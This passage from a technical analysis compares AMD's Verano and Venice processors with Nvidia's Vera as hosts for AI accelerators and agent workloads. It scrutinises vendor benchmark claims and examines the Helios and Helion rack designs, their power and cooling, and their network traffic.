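| Highest clock | 5.3 GHz | Not published | 5 GHz |
| L3 cache | 288 MB | 164 MB | 384 MB |
| Memory type | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X | DDR5 |
| Largest capacity | 1.5 TB | 1.5 TB | 4 TB with 256 GB modules |
| Memory bandwidth | 819 GB/s | 1.2 TB/s | 1,024 GB/s (RDIMM) or 1,638 GB/s (MRDIMM) |
| Link to the GPUs, each way | xGMI, 224 GB/s per 16 lanes | NVLink-C2C, 900 GB/s in total | PCIe 6, 128 GB/s per 16 lanes |
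| Power | Up to 500 W for the platform | 250–450 W | 500 W |
| Availability | Second half of 2027 | First systems delivered in 2026 | From the fourth quarter of 2026 |

### How Vera is built

Vera is the first Nvidia processor with cores Nvidia designed itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*. Its predecessor, Grace, used a standard Arm core. Nvidia calls the new core Olympus and puts all 88 cores on one die, where AMD would use several CCDs.

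Vera's single die lets a thread use any part of the 164 MB of L3, while a thread on the fast Verano can use only the 48 MB of its own CCD. With all cores busy, Verano has more L3 per core, at 4 MB compared with 1.9 MB. Vera also differs in how it runs two threads on a core. Nvidia says each core physically divides its resources between them, so neither can slow the other by competing for the same circuits. On a host processor, this could make the time it takes to launch GPU work more predictable.

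Nvidia confirms that Vera has 1.5 TB of replaceable LPDDR5X memory and a bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s, 50% more than Verano's. AMD describes a Vera test system with eight memory modules, and Verano probably has six. A third more modules, each running 12.5% faster, would account for the whole difference in bandwidth.

Nvidia rates NVLink-C2C, the link between Vera and the GPUs, at 1.8 TB/s, which TechSpot notes is double the speed of Grace's link. Nvidia's figure adds the two directions together, so the link carries 900 GB/s each way. Each Vera works with two Rubin GPUs, which get 450 GB/s each if they share the link evenly. At that speed, a 20 GB KV cache takes at least 0.04 seconds to copy, compared with 0.09 seconds over 16 lanes of Verano's xGMI.

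Four of Verano's xGMI links could provide nearly as much total bandwidth as Vera's link to its GPUs, but they would serve four accelerators instead of two. Vera's memory has a third more bandwidth than that link, whereas Verano's memory would have slightly less than four busy xGMI links could use.

### What x86 and Arm mean for existing software

AMD's processors use the x86 instruction set, and Vera uses Arm's. A program compiled for x86 consists of x86 instructions, so it cannot run directly on Vera. Its developer has to recompile it for Arm, or the customer has to run it through a translator, which slows it down.

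Developers have already ported much server software to Arm. Linux, the main open-source databases and the common programming languages run on both x86 and Arm, partly because Amazon and other cloud companies have rented out Arm servers for years. A Python script usually runs unchanged, but many Python libraries have compiled parts that need Arm versions.

Some programs need more than recompiling to run on Arm. Engineers sometimes write the most time-critical code by hand for AVX-512, x86 instructions that process many numbers at once, and would have to rewrite it for Arm's equivalent, SVE2. x86 also has stricter rules about the order in which other cores see changes to memory, so a multithreaded program that lacks proper synchronization may work for years on x86 and then fail occasionally on Arm. For closed-source software, the customer depends on the supplier for an Arm version.

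A host node runs a fairly short list of programs, mainly the operating system, the GPU drivers and the serving software. Nvidia supplies or supports many of these for its own GPUs, so it can do most of the work of adapting them to Vera. An agent sandbox, however, has to run whatever the customer's projects contain. If a company's own servers use x86, an agent on Vera would either build and test an Arm version of the company's software or run the x86 version more slowly through a translator. Passing a test on the Arm version would be weaker evidence that the x86 version works than passing it on the x86 version itself.

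AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) presents x86 as a way to avoid the cost of switching to another architecture. The argument is good when applied to sandboxes and business servers, but weaker for host processors, the role AMD designed Verano to fill.

### The claim of 3.3 times per rack

AMD made its largest claim against Vera in June 2026. It said that a rack of 256-core Venice servers would do 3.3 times as much work as a rack of Vera servers if each rack could use 100 kilowatts. AMD did not have a Vera to test, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD fires back at Nvidia*. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) explains how the company arrived at the figure:

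1. AMD started with earlier results for six server workloads on Grace and on the EPYC 9965, its 192-core processor of the previous generation.
2. It multiplied the Grace results by 1.63 to estimate Vera, because Vera had been 63% faster than Grace on average in selected tests by the website Phoronix.
3. It multiplied the EPYC 9965 results by about 1.7 to estimate Venice.
4. It estimated that a Venice server with two processors needs 1.41 times as much power as a Vera server, so only 0.71 times as many fit within the rack's power limit.
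5. It multiplied the estimated performance of one server by the number of servers.

The estimated lead ranges from 2.4 times in SPECrate 2017, a standard test of general computing, to 4.05 times in a database test. The geometric mean is 3.3 times.

This result depends heavily on the factor of 1.63, which is an average over a mix of programs. AMD applied it to all six workloads, although Vera probably improved more in some than in others. Nvidia promises that Vera will have twice the performance of Grace, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike*. With a factor of 2, AMD's method gives a lead of 2.7 times.

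AMD's later figures also suggest a smaller lead. The June model implies that one Venice server does 3.4 times as much work as one Vera server in SPECrate. Six weeks later, AMD put the lead at 2.2 times in the 2026 version of the test, using Nvidia's published score for Vera. With that ratio, the lead per rack in SPECrate falls from 2.4 to about 1.6 times. The two versions of the test contain different programs, which may explain part of the drop.

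AMD calls the June result a "directional comparison" and does not present it as a measurement of real racks. It also acknowledges that the six workloads represent services that agents use, such as web servers and databases, rather than an agent's complete work.

AMD's claims about the number of agents involve even less testing. To calculate agents per watt, AMD counts one agent for each thread and divides by the processor's power rating. A 256-core Venice rated at 400 watts gets 512 ÷ 400 = 1.28 agents per watt, and Vera gets 176 ÷ 450 = 0.39. AMD warns in a footnote that actual capacity depends on the workload, memory and software.

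Nvidia takes a similar shortcut when it advertises more than 22,500 simultaneous environments for a rack of 256 Veras, which is the number of cores (256 × 88 = 22,528). AMD's counting method would give 144 agents for the 72-core Verano and 176 for Vera, but these totals don't help a customer decide which processor would keep GPUs busier.

### The claim of 20% per core

The claim that AMD made in July has better support. AMD (2026) compared the 96-core, high-frequency Venice with Vera in SPECrate 2026, which runs many copies of a set of programs at once and measures the total work done. Both systems had two processors, and both companies used the same version of the GCC compiler:

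- Venice: 1,210 points ÷ 192 cores = 6.3 per core
- Vera: 925 points ÷ 176 cores = 5.3 per core

Nvidia measured Vera's score on a pre-production system. AMD describes the Venice score in a footnote as an estimate based on engineering projections. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD did run the test, but had to label the result "estimated" because it had not submitted it to the organization behind SPECrate.

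AMD misleadingly labels the result "single core performance" on its slide. The figure is the throughput of a fully loaded system divided by its number of cores. A thread running alone has far more power, cache and memory bandwidth, so the gap between the two processors could be different with one thread.

Power also explains part of Venice's lead. AMD set Venice to 600 watts for this comparison, according to Tom's Hardware, although the EPYC 9686F it sells is rated at 500. At 600 watts, Venice had 6.25 watts per core, compared with 5.1 for Vera at its highest rating. The two are about equally efficient, at least by their ratings, because Venice had 22% more power per core for 20% more performance.

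AMD has published other per-core figures for a 96-core Venice, from 1.11 times Vera's performance in June to 1.7 times in another July footnote. For the 1.7 figure, AMD used its own compiler for Venice and an older version of GCC for Vera. The 1.2 figure is more reliable because it is based on Nvidia's own score and the same compiler for both processors. AMD repeated the 1.2 figure in September, in results that Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* describes as the first official ones. TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026) gives 2.24 times for the 256-core model, almost the same as in July.

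AMD has also measured work that resembles what agents do. For *Agentic AI* (2026), its engineers recorded and replayed several agents' commands and tested web servers, databases and document search. Across all stages, the 256-core Venice was on average 2.74 times as fast as Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P. These tests did not include Vera.

### Tests outside AMD

Phoronix, which specializes in Linux hardware, ran the first outside tests of Vera in May at Nvidia's invitation (Larabel, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*). The tests took place at Nvidia's headquarters, and Nvidia selected the workloads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*. The workloads included compiling code and running Python and Java programs.

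Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reports that Vera was on average 55% faster than the Xeon 6980P and 10% faster than the EPYC 9575F, a 5 GHz processor of the previous generation that AMD uses as a host in its own tests. Nvidia did not allow power measurements, so the results cannot show which processor is more efficient. Larabel nevertheless called Vera the "most formidable competition" that Intel and AMD had faced, in a passage that Nvidia quotes.

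These results seem to contradict AMD's, but the two companies emphasize different strengths. Vera has relatively few cores, but they are very fast. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* found from Nvidia's own SPEC results that Vera beat Zen 5 in every single-threaded integer test, even after allowing for a 5 GHz version of AMD's processor. Under full load, however, two Veras scored only 3% more than two 128-core EPYC 9755s, and some published results for that EPYC are higher than Vera's.

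Zen 6 narrows or removes Vera's advantage in speed per core. By AMD's figures, Zen 6 does about 20% more work per cycle than Zen 5 in ordinary applications. A Venice with the same core count and clock speed as the EPYC 9575F should therefore be about 9% faster than Vera in Larabel's selection of programs (1.20 ÷ 1.10 = 1.09).

Tom's Hardware has since tested both companies' processors. It ran a Vera without GPUs for *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center*, and it wrote in the headline of *AMD Zen 6 EPYC 'Venice' deep dive and benchmarking* that the EPYC 9686F "outclasses" Vera. This supports AMD's claim for the Venice model most similar to the fast Verano.

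### What carries over to Verano

The per-core result is the most likely to carry over to Verano, because the fast Verano uses the same Zen 6 core as the EPYC 9686F. It also has a slightly higher top clock speed and up to 6.9 watts per core, more than Venice had in AMD's comparison. But it has a third less memory bandwidth per core than a Venice with MRDIMMs, and probably higher memory latency.

If these differences cancel out, each version of Verano has the same SPECrate 2026 score per core as the corresponding Venice. The next table is based on this assumption and uses half of each published two-processor score as the score for one processor.

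| Processor | Cores | Points per core | Points per processor | Compared with Vera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 88 | 5.3 | 463 | 1.00 |
| Verano, fast version | 72 | 6.3 (assumed) | 454 | 0.98 |
| Venice, high-frequency | 96 | 6.3 | 605 | 1.31 |
| Verano, dense version | 192 | 4.0 (assumed) | 776 | 1.68 |
| Venice, 256 cores | 256 | 4.0 | 1,035 | 2.24 |

If AMD's 20% claim holds for Verano, the 72-core version would do about as much work under full load as Vera, because its faster cores make up for having 16 fewer of them. The dense version would do considerably more, but that estimate is less certain because its 192 cores would share half the memory bandwidth of the fastest Venice.

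The figure of 3.3 times per rack does not apply to Verano, because it describes racks full of 256-core processors running business software, while Verano will share its rack's power with accelerators. Even an accurate version of that comparison would not show how well Verano supplies those accelerators with data.

SPECrate doesn't show this either, because it involves no GPU. In the closest test, an Nvidia B200 GPU read a model's weights from host memory. AMD ran it with EPYC and Xeon hosts but not with Vera. The link to the GPU limited the speed, so for this kind of work, the difference between Vera's link and Verano's should matter more than a 20% difference between their cores. Single-thread speed matters more when the host launches many small pieces of GPU work, but no published test compares Vera with Zen 6 on that task.

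### Is Verano AMD's answer to Vera?

Tom's Hardware called Verano the "most direct competitor to Vera" in July, and AMD vice president Ravi Kuppuswamy jokingly called it the "Vera-No". Verano and Vera both use replaceable LPDDR5X modules, support up to 1.5 TB of memory, and have fewer and faster cores than the densest server processors. Each connects to its own company's GPUs over a link faster than PCIe 6.

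Nvidia also sells Vera for servers without GPUs. It offers air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers with one or two Veras, and a rack of 256 Veras for running agents' sandboxes. In a server with two Veras, NVLink-C2C can connect them to each other instead of to GPUs. Nvidia has delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI.

For sandboxes, AMD's main competitor to Vera is the 256-core Venice. AMD estimates that a Venice rack can hold 1.91 times as many cores as Nvidia's rack while using 26% less power. Nvidia described Vera as a new category of processor and argued that speed per core matters more than core count, because an agent has to wait for each tool to finish. Experiments by Adiletta and colleagues partly support this argument, since a single agent gained more from a higher clock speed than from extra cores.

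Verano is therefore an answer to Vera as a host, while Venice competes with it elsewhere, although the 192-core Verano could blur this division.

Few customers will choose directly between Verano and Vera. The fast links work only with suitable GPUs, so a customer who wants Rubin GPUs has a strong reason to choose Vera, and one who wants AMD's MI500 has a strong reason to choose Verano. The choice will probably depend on the price, supply and software of the GPUs. Nvidia has also announced Rosa, Vera's successor, which may compete with Verano for part of Verano's time on the market.

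### The case for choosing Venice now

A customer who needs accelerators in the next few months cannot wait for Verano. High-frequency Venice does the same job, and its clock speeds and power ratings are published for each model, along with independent test results. Waiting a year for a somewhat better host would make sense only if the customer could also wait for the accelerators, which do most of the computing.

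Venice is also the more flexible choice. It can host accelerators from different companies over PCIe 6, and an owner can later move the memory and accelerators to another SP7 server. Its DDR5 offers more capacity and better protection against errors. AMD plans an SP7 version of Florence, the next EPYC generation, for 2028, but today's boards may not accept it.

Two of the 5 GHz models suit different kinds of host. The EPYC 9686F has 96 cores for systems that prepare a lot of data for the GPUs. The EPYC 9586F divides the same 500 watts among 64 cores and has a higher base clock, which should help when several cores launch GPU work at once. In June, AMD estimated that under full load a 64-core Venice would do 27% more work per core than Vera, and a 96-core Venice 11% more.

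Venice's main disadvantage as a host is its slower link to the accelerators. A customer whose accelerators support xGMI and constantly fetch data from host memory has more reason to wait for Verano.

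## Which racks Verano is for: Helion, Helios and the 2027 MI500 rack

AMD has confirmed Verano for one rack, Helios 500, which will follow this year's Helios accelerator rack and use MI500 accelerators. AMD introduced Helion at the same summit where Su showed the Verano chip, but Helion is a separate design for running agents, and its announced versions use Venice.

| | Helios | Helios 500 | Helion |
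|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Training and running large models | Presumably the same | Running agents and their tools |
| Accelerators | 72 MI455X | MI500 series, number not published | None, or up to 16 MI350P |
| Processors | 18 Venice | Verano, number not published | Up to 128 Venice |
| Outside width | About 48 inches | Not published | About 24 inches |
| Reported power | Up to 246 kW | Not published | Processor-only: about 120 kW with liquid cooling, 60 kW with air |
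| Planned arrival | Second half of 2026 | 2027 | November 2026 |

### Helios: one host for four accelerators

AMD designed the servers, GPUs and network of Helios as one machine. Its 72 GPUs and 18 Venice processors sit in 18 thin, removable servers called blades. Each blade has four GPUs and one processor, according to Killian (2026) in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*.

TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* describes three networks in the rack. Salina cards handle traffic with users and storage, Vulcano cards connect the rack to other racks, and switch trays connect the GPUs to one another. The GPUs can therefore exchange results without going through a host processor, but they still need the hosts to launch their work.

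This dependence grows with the size of the model. If a model occupies all 72 GPUs, 18 hosts have to launch each round of work on time, and a delay on one blade can hold up the other 17. If each host is independently late in 1% of rounds, at least one will be late in about 17% of rounds (1 − 0.99¹⁸). Such a rack therefore needs hosts that are consistently on time, not just fast on average.

AMD and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric have published a data center design for Helios that supports up to 246 kW per rack, according to TechNews' *AMD Helios 支援 246 kW AI 機櫃，電力架構再升級* (2026). Eighteen host processors at 500 W each would use 9 kW, less than 4% of that. The design can scale to a 10.4 MW cluster, enough for about 42 racks at full power.

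AMD based Helios on Open Rack Wide (AMD, 2025), a double-width format that Meta introduced in October 2025 to make more room for power, cooling and repairs.

AMD said in July that Helios was in production. According to TBR, AMD also said that shipments would begin late in the third quarter and increase in the fourth. OpenAI plans to start using its first racks in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's agreement with AMD covers up to 2 gigawatts of Helios. At 246 kW per rack, that would be about 8,100 racks with 146,000 host processors. The real number will differ because cooling may take some of the power and racks may use less than their maximum. Still, a single customer can need a very large number of host processors, which explains why AMD would develop one mainly for this job.

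Some of this demand is not fully independent of AMD. HPE has announced a billion-scale Helios order from the cloud company Vultr, but Rißka points out in *Helios Rack* that AMD invested in Vultr in 2024. Fierce Network notes that AMD also has a stake in Anthropic.

### Helios 500: the rack with Verano

In its July press release, AMD lists the main parts of Helios 500 as MI500 GPUs, Verano processors, and network chips code-named Como and Monza. AMD gives 2027 as the year for the MI500 but no separate date for the rack. StorageReview puts Verano platforms in the second half of 2027, so complete racks are unlikely to arrive much earlier.

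The release does not give the number of GPUs the rack will hold. A figure of 144 dates from 2025 and is best read as an early plan. AMD has since changed at least one other part of that plan, the network chips.

The number of Veranos is also unpublished, and so is the choice between the 72-core and 192-core versions. If AMD keeps four accelerators per host and uses the 72-core version, the hosts would add up as follows:

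| | Helios today | 72 accelerators, with Verano | 144 accelerators, with Verano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processors | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Host cores | 1,728 (96 each) | 1,296 | 2,592 |
| Host memory | 18 TB | Up to 27 TB | Up to 54 TB |
| Power of the hosts | 9 kW | Up to 9 kW | Up to 18 kW |

The first column assumes the fast 96-core Venice and the 1 TB of DDR5 per host that StorageReview reports. A Verano rack with 72 accelerators would have 25% fewer host cores than Helios and up to 50% more host memory.

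By the earlier estimate, LPDDR5X saves 11 to 17 watts per processor. That comes to 0.2 to 0.3 kW for 18 hosts, or about 0.1% of a 246 kW rack. Even three times that saving would be less than half a percent. Power alone is therefore a weak reason to change the memory in an accelerator rack. The flat shape of the LPDDR5X modules and Verano's faster links to the accelerators are probably better reasons to change the host.

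Customers with a Helios rack probably can't upgrade it to Verano by swapping only the host processor. Verano needs its own circuit board, so at least the processor part of each blade would have to change. AMD has not announced an upgrade kit.

Verano may also be AMD's newest rack host for only a short time. The July release already names the next rack, Helios 600, which combines MI600 GPUs, planned for 2028, with Verano's successor, Ferrara. Customers could still buy Helios 500 after that.

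### Helion: a rack for the agents' own work

Helion is a blueprint that other companies use to build racks. AMD plans to give the specification to the Open Compute Project (OCP) so that others can develop it further. AMD's announcement, as reported in *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026), gives two example configurations.

The processor-only rack is for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. It holds up to 32,768 cores for running agents and connects to separate racks of GPUs for the model's arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* identifies the processor as the 256-core EPYC 9996, which gives the number of chips:

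32,768 cores ÷ 256 cores per processor = 128 processors

Together they run 65,536 threads. Nvidia's rack of 256 Veras has 22,528 cores, so Helion has about 45% more cores. In July, AMD estimated that the same processor would provide 2.08 times as many cores per rack as Vera, but that comparison limited each rack to 100 kW.

The mixed rack combines EPYC servers with up to 16 MI350P accelerators, for businesses that want agents and models in one place. According to AMD's July footnotes, the MI350P is a PCIe card with 144 GB of memory, and AMD tested eight of them in an ordinary Dell server. Sixteen cards have 2.3 TB of memory, compared with 31 TB of GPU memory in Helios. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes 500 GB and would fit on eight cards with room for users' data. So the mixed rack can run large open models, but for far fewer users than Helios.

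AMD estimates the price of a server with eight MI350P cards at about $327,000. Two of these servers would cost about $654,000, excluding the processor-only servers, the network and the rack.

Helion also includes a token router, software that chooses a model for each request. According to *最高支持3.2万个CPU核心！AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架，兼顾纯CPU与GPU混合配置* (李, 2026), the router can send requests to frontier or open models. An agent might use an open model inside the rack to summarize a log file and then a stronger model in the cloud to find the bug.

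Helion uses a standard OCP rack, 21 inches wide inside and about 24 inches outside. ServerNews' *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026) lists it as Open Rack version 3 with a height of 44 units, while Tom's Hardware lists it as version 4. An Open Rack unit is 48 millimeters high, so 44 units provide 2.1 meters of mounting space. A full rack averages almost three processors per unit, counting the units occupied by power supplies and switches.

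Several large server makers support the design. 박 (2026), in *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합*, lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai (Foxconn). Thomas (2026), in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*, adds the network company Cisco.

### Power and cooling

AMD said from the start that Helion would come in liquid-cooled and air-cooled versions, but gave few details. In *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*, Udinmwen (2026) complained that the presentation was "silent on power and cooling" and warned that the rack could be more than traditional data centers can handle.

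A month later, EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026) gave ratings for the processor-only racks of about 120 kW with liquid cooling and 60 kW with air. It names no source for them, so they need checking against what the processors use:

- 128 processors × 600 watts = 76.8 kW
- 128 processors × 400 watts = 51.2 kW

The first line uses the standard rating of the 256-core Venice, and the second uses the lower setting at which AMD calculates its agents per watt. At 600 watts per processor, a 120 kW rack has a plausible 43 kW left for memory, network cards, pumps and power supply losses.

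Air-cooled racks are rated for 60 kW, so they probably hold fewer processors than a full rack. A full rack's processors alone would exceed 60 kW at 600 watts each. At 400 watts each, they would leave 8.8 kW, or 69 watts per processor, which is probably too little for 16 memory modules, a network card and the fans. If each processor and its surrounding parts need as much power as in the 120 kW rack, 60 kW is enough for 64 processors and 16,384 cores.

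Even 60 kW of heat is a lot to remove with air. If the air warms by 15 °C as it passes through the rack, the fans have to move about 3.3 cubic meters per second. AMD promotes Helion as a way to run agents in customers' existing IT infrastructure. That may be true of a partly filled rack, but many older server rooms would need new power and cooling for a full one.

Two liquid-cooled Helion racks side by side are about as wide as one Helios rack and use about the same power, 240 kW compared with 246 kW. A data center operator could therefore replace 72 accelerators and their hosts with 65,536 processor cores in roughly the same space.

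### Helion's date: November 2026 or 2027?

According to AMD's announcement, as Gibson relays it, partners are developing the Helion racks and plan to make them available in November 2026. ServerNews, which links to AMD's press release, gives the same month, as do Thomas, 박 and 李. According to the headline in Tom's Hardware, however, Helion ships "next year", meaning 2027.

AMD's planned date was therefore November 2026. In the announcement, "available" could mean that customers can order a rack or that manufacturers are delivering it, and Tom's Hardware may have meant later deliveries. The report of more than ten certified models on 12 November suggests that the partners were close to schedule, but certification does not prove that any customer has received a rack.

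### Is there a Helion with Verano?

In its November article on Verano, ServerNews named Helion as an example of a host node that would suit SB1, Verano's platform. This is the main reason to connect Helion with Verano, apart from the event they shared. AMD's announcement of Helion does not mention Verano, and a Verano version of Helion is unconfirmed.

The 32,768-core rack cannot be a Verano rack, because 32,768 is not a multiple of 72 or 192. The dates also conflict, since partners planned the first Helion racks for November 2026 and Verano is due in the second half of 2027. The announcement's wording alone would allow Verano, because it refers to "6th Gen AMD EPYC processors", a family that includes it.

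A later version is possible, since AMD says customers can create almost any configuration they need. But Verano would be an odd choice for a rack without accelerators. With 128 of the 192-core processors, the rack would have 24,576 cores, a quarter fewer than with Venice. The processors would use up to 64 kW instead of 77 kW, but slightly more per core. Each core would also have less memory bandwidth than in a Venice with the fastest memory modules.

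ServerNews may have been thinking of the mixed rack's accelerator servers, which need a host processor. But the MI350P is a PCIe card, so it would not benefit from Verano's faster xGMI links. Verano would make more sense in a future Helion with accelerators that support xGMI. The air cooler that Dynatron lists for SB1 would suit such a rack, but also many other servers.

### The cost of separating agents from GPUs

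The processor-only Helion depends on the idea that agents should run in one rack and their models in another, which some analysts question. Analysts interviewed by Thomas expect this separation to keep accelerators busier, but they warn that the extra network traffic could complicate deployment and reduce the savings.

The argument for putting processors in a separate rack is mostly about the ratio of accelerators to processors. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Thomas that the industry expects to go from 16 accelerators per processor to four, and eventually to one. Helios has four accelerators per processor. Reaching one would require 54 more processors per Helios, which do not fit in the rack. A full Helion has enough for two Helios racks, with 20 processors to spare. Based on Helion's 120 kW rating, the 54 processors and their surrounding parts would use about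 51 kW, adding a fifth to the power of each Helios.

Separate racks also let the owner change the ratio of processors to GPUs later. A company whose agents start compiling more code can add processors without buying GPUs. Gartner analyst Kanishka Chauhan considers this less new than AMD does, because processors already handle much of the coordination around models.

How much traffic separation causes depends on what the agents send. Suppose that each of Helion's 65,536 threads runs one agent, and that every agent sends a prompt of 100,000 tokens every ten seconds. At 4 bytes per token:

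65,536 × 400,000 bytes ÷ 10 seconds = 2.6 GB/s, or 21 Gb/s

AMD lists a network bandwidth of up to 102.4 Tb/s for Helion, almost 5,000 times as much. If every agent instead sent a 1 MB screenshot each second, the traffic would reach 524 Gb/s, about 0.5% of that maximum.

Thomas reports that AMD has not specified how it calculated the 102.4 Tb/s figure. It equals 128 connections of 800 Gb/s, which would be one for each processor in a full rack. It is also the capacity of a single large Ethernet switch chip, which may be the more likely origin because ServerNews lists the figure under the mixed rack. In either case, the bandwidth reaching the GPU racks could be much lower.

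Ordinary text and pictures are thus unlikely to overload the network. Searches in large document collections are more likely to do so, as the experiment by Chang and colleagues showed. An operator could avoid much of the search traffic by keeping the document index in the same rack as the agents that search it.

Network delay also matters when the token router sends requests to a distant cloud. At an assumed 50 milliseconds per round trip, an agent that calls its model 100 times would spend five seconds waiting on the network. Within a data center, a message usually takes well under a millisecond, which is negligible next to the several seconds a model takes to answer.

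A stronger objection is that separate racks add cost, because they need network cards, switches and cables, and people to run them. If separation raises the accelerators' output by 5%, it lowers the cost of each answer only when it adds less than 5% to the cost of the whole system. AMD has not published figures for the gain in output or the added cost.

AMD's announcement does not discuss the overhead of network traffic. AMD comes closest when it describes the mixed rack, which keeps agents and models together, and promises that partners can match processors and GPUs to each customer's work. The mixed rack avoids most of the traffic between racks for a business whose models fit on 16 MI350P cards. A hyperscaler with thousands of accelerators does not have that option and would have to measure its own agents' traffic before deciding how far from the GPUs to run the agents.
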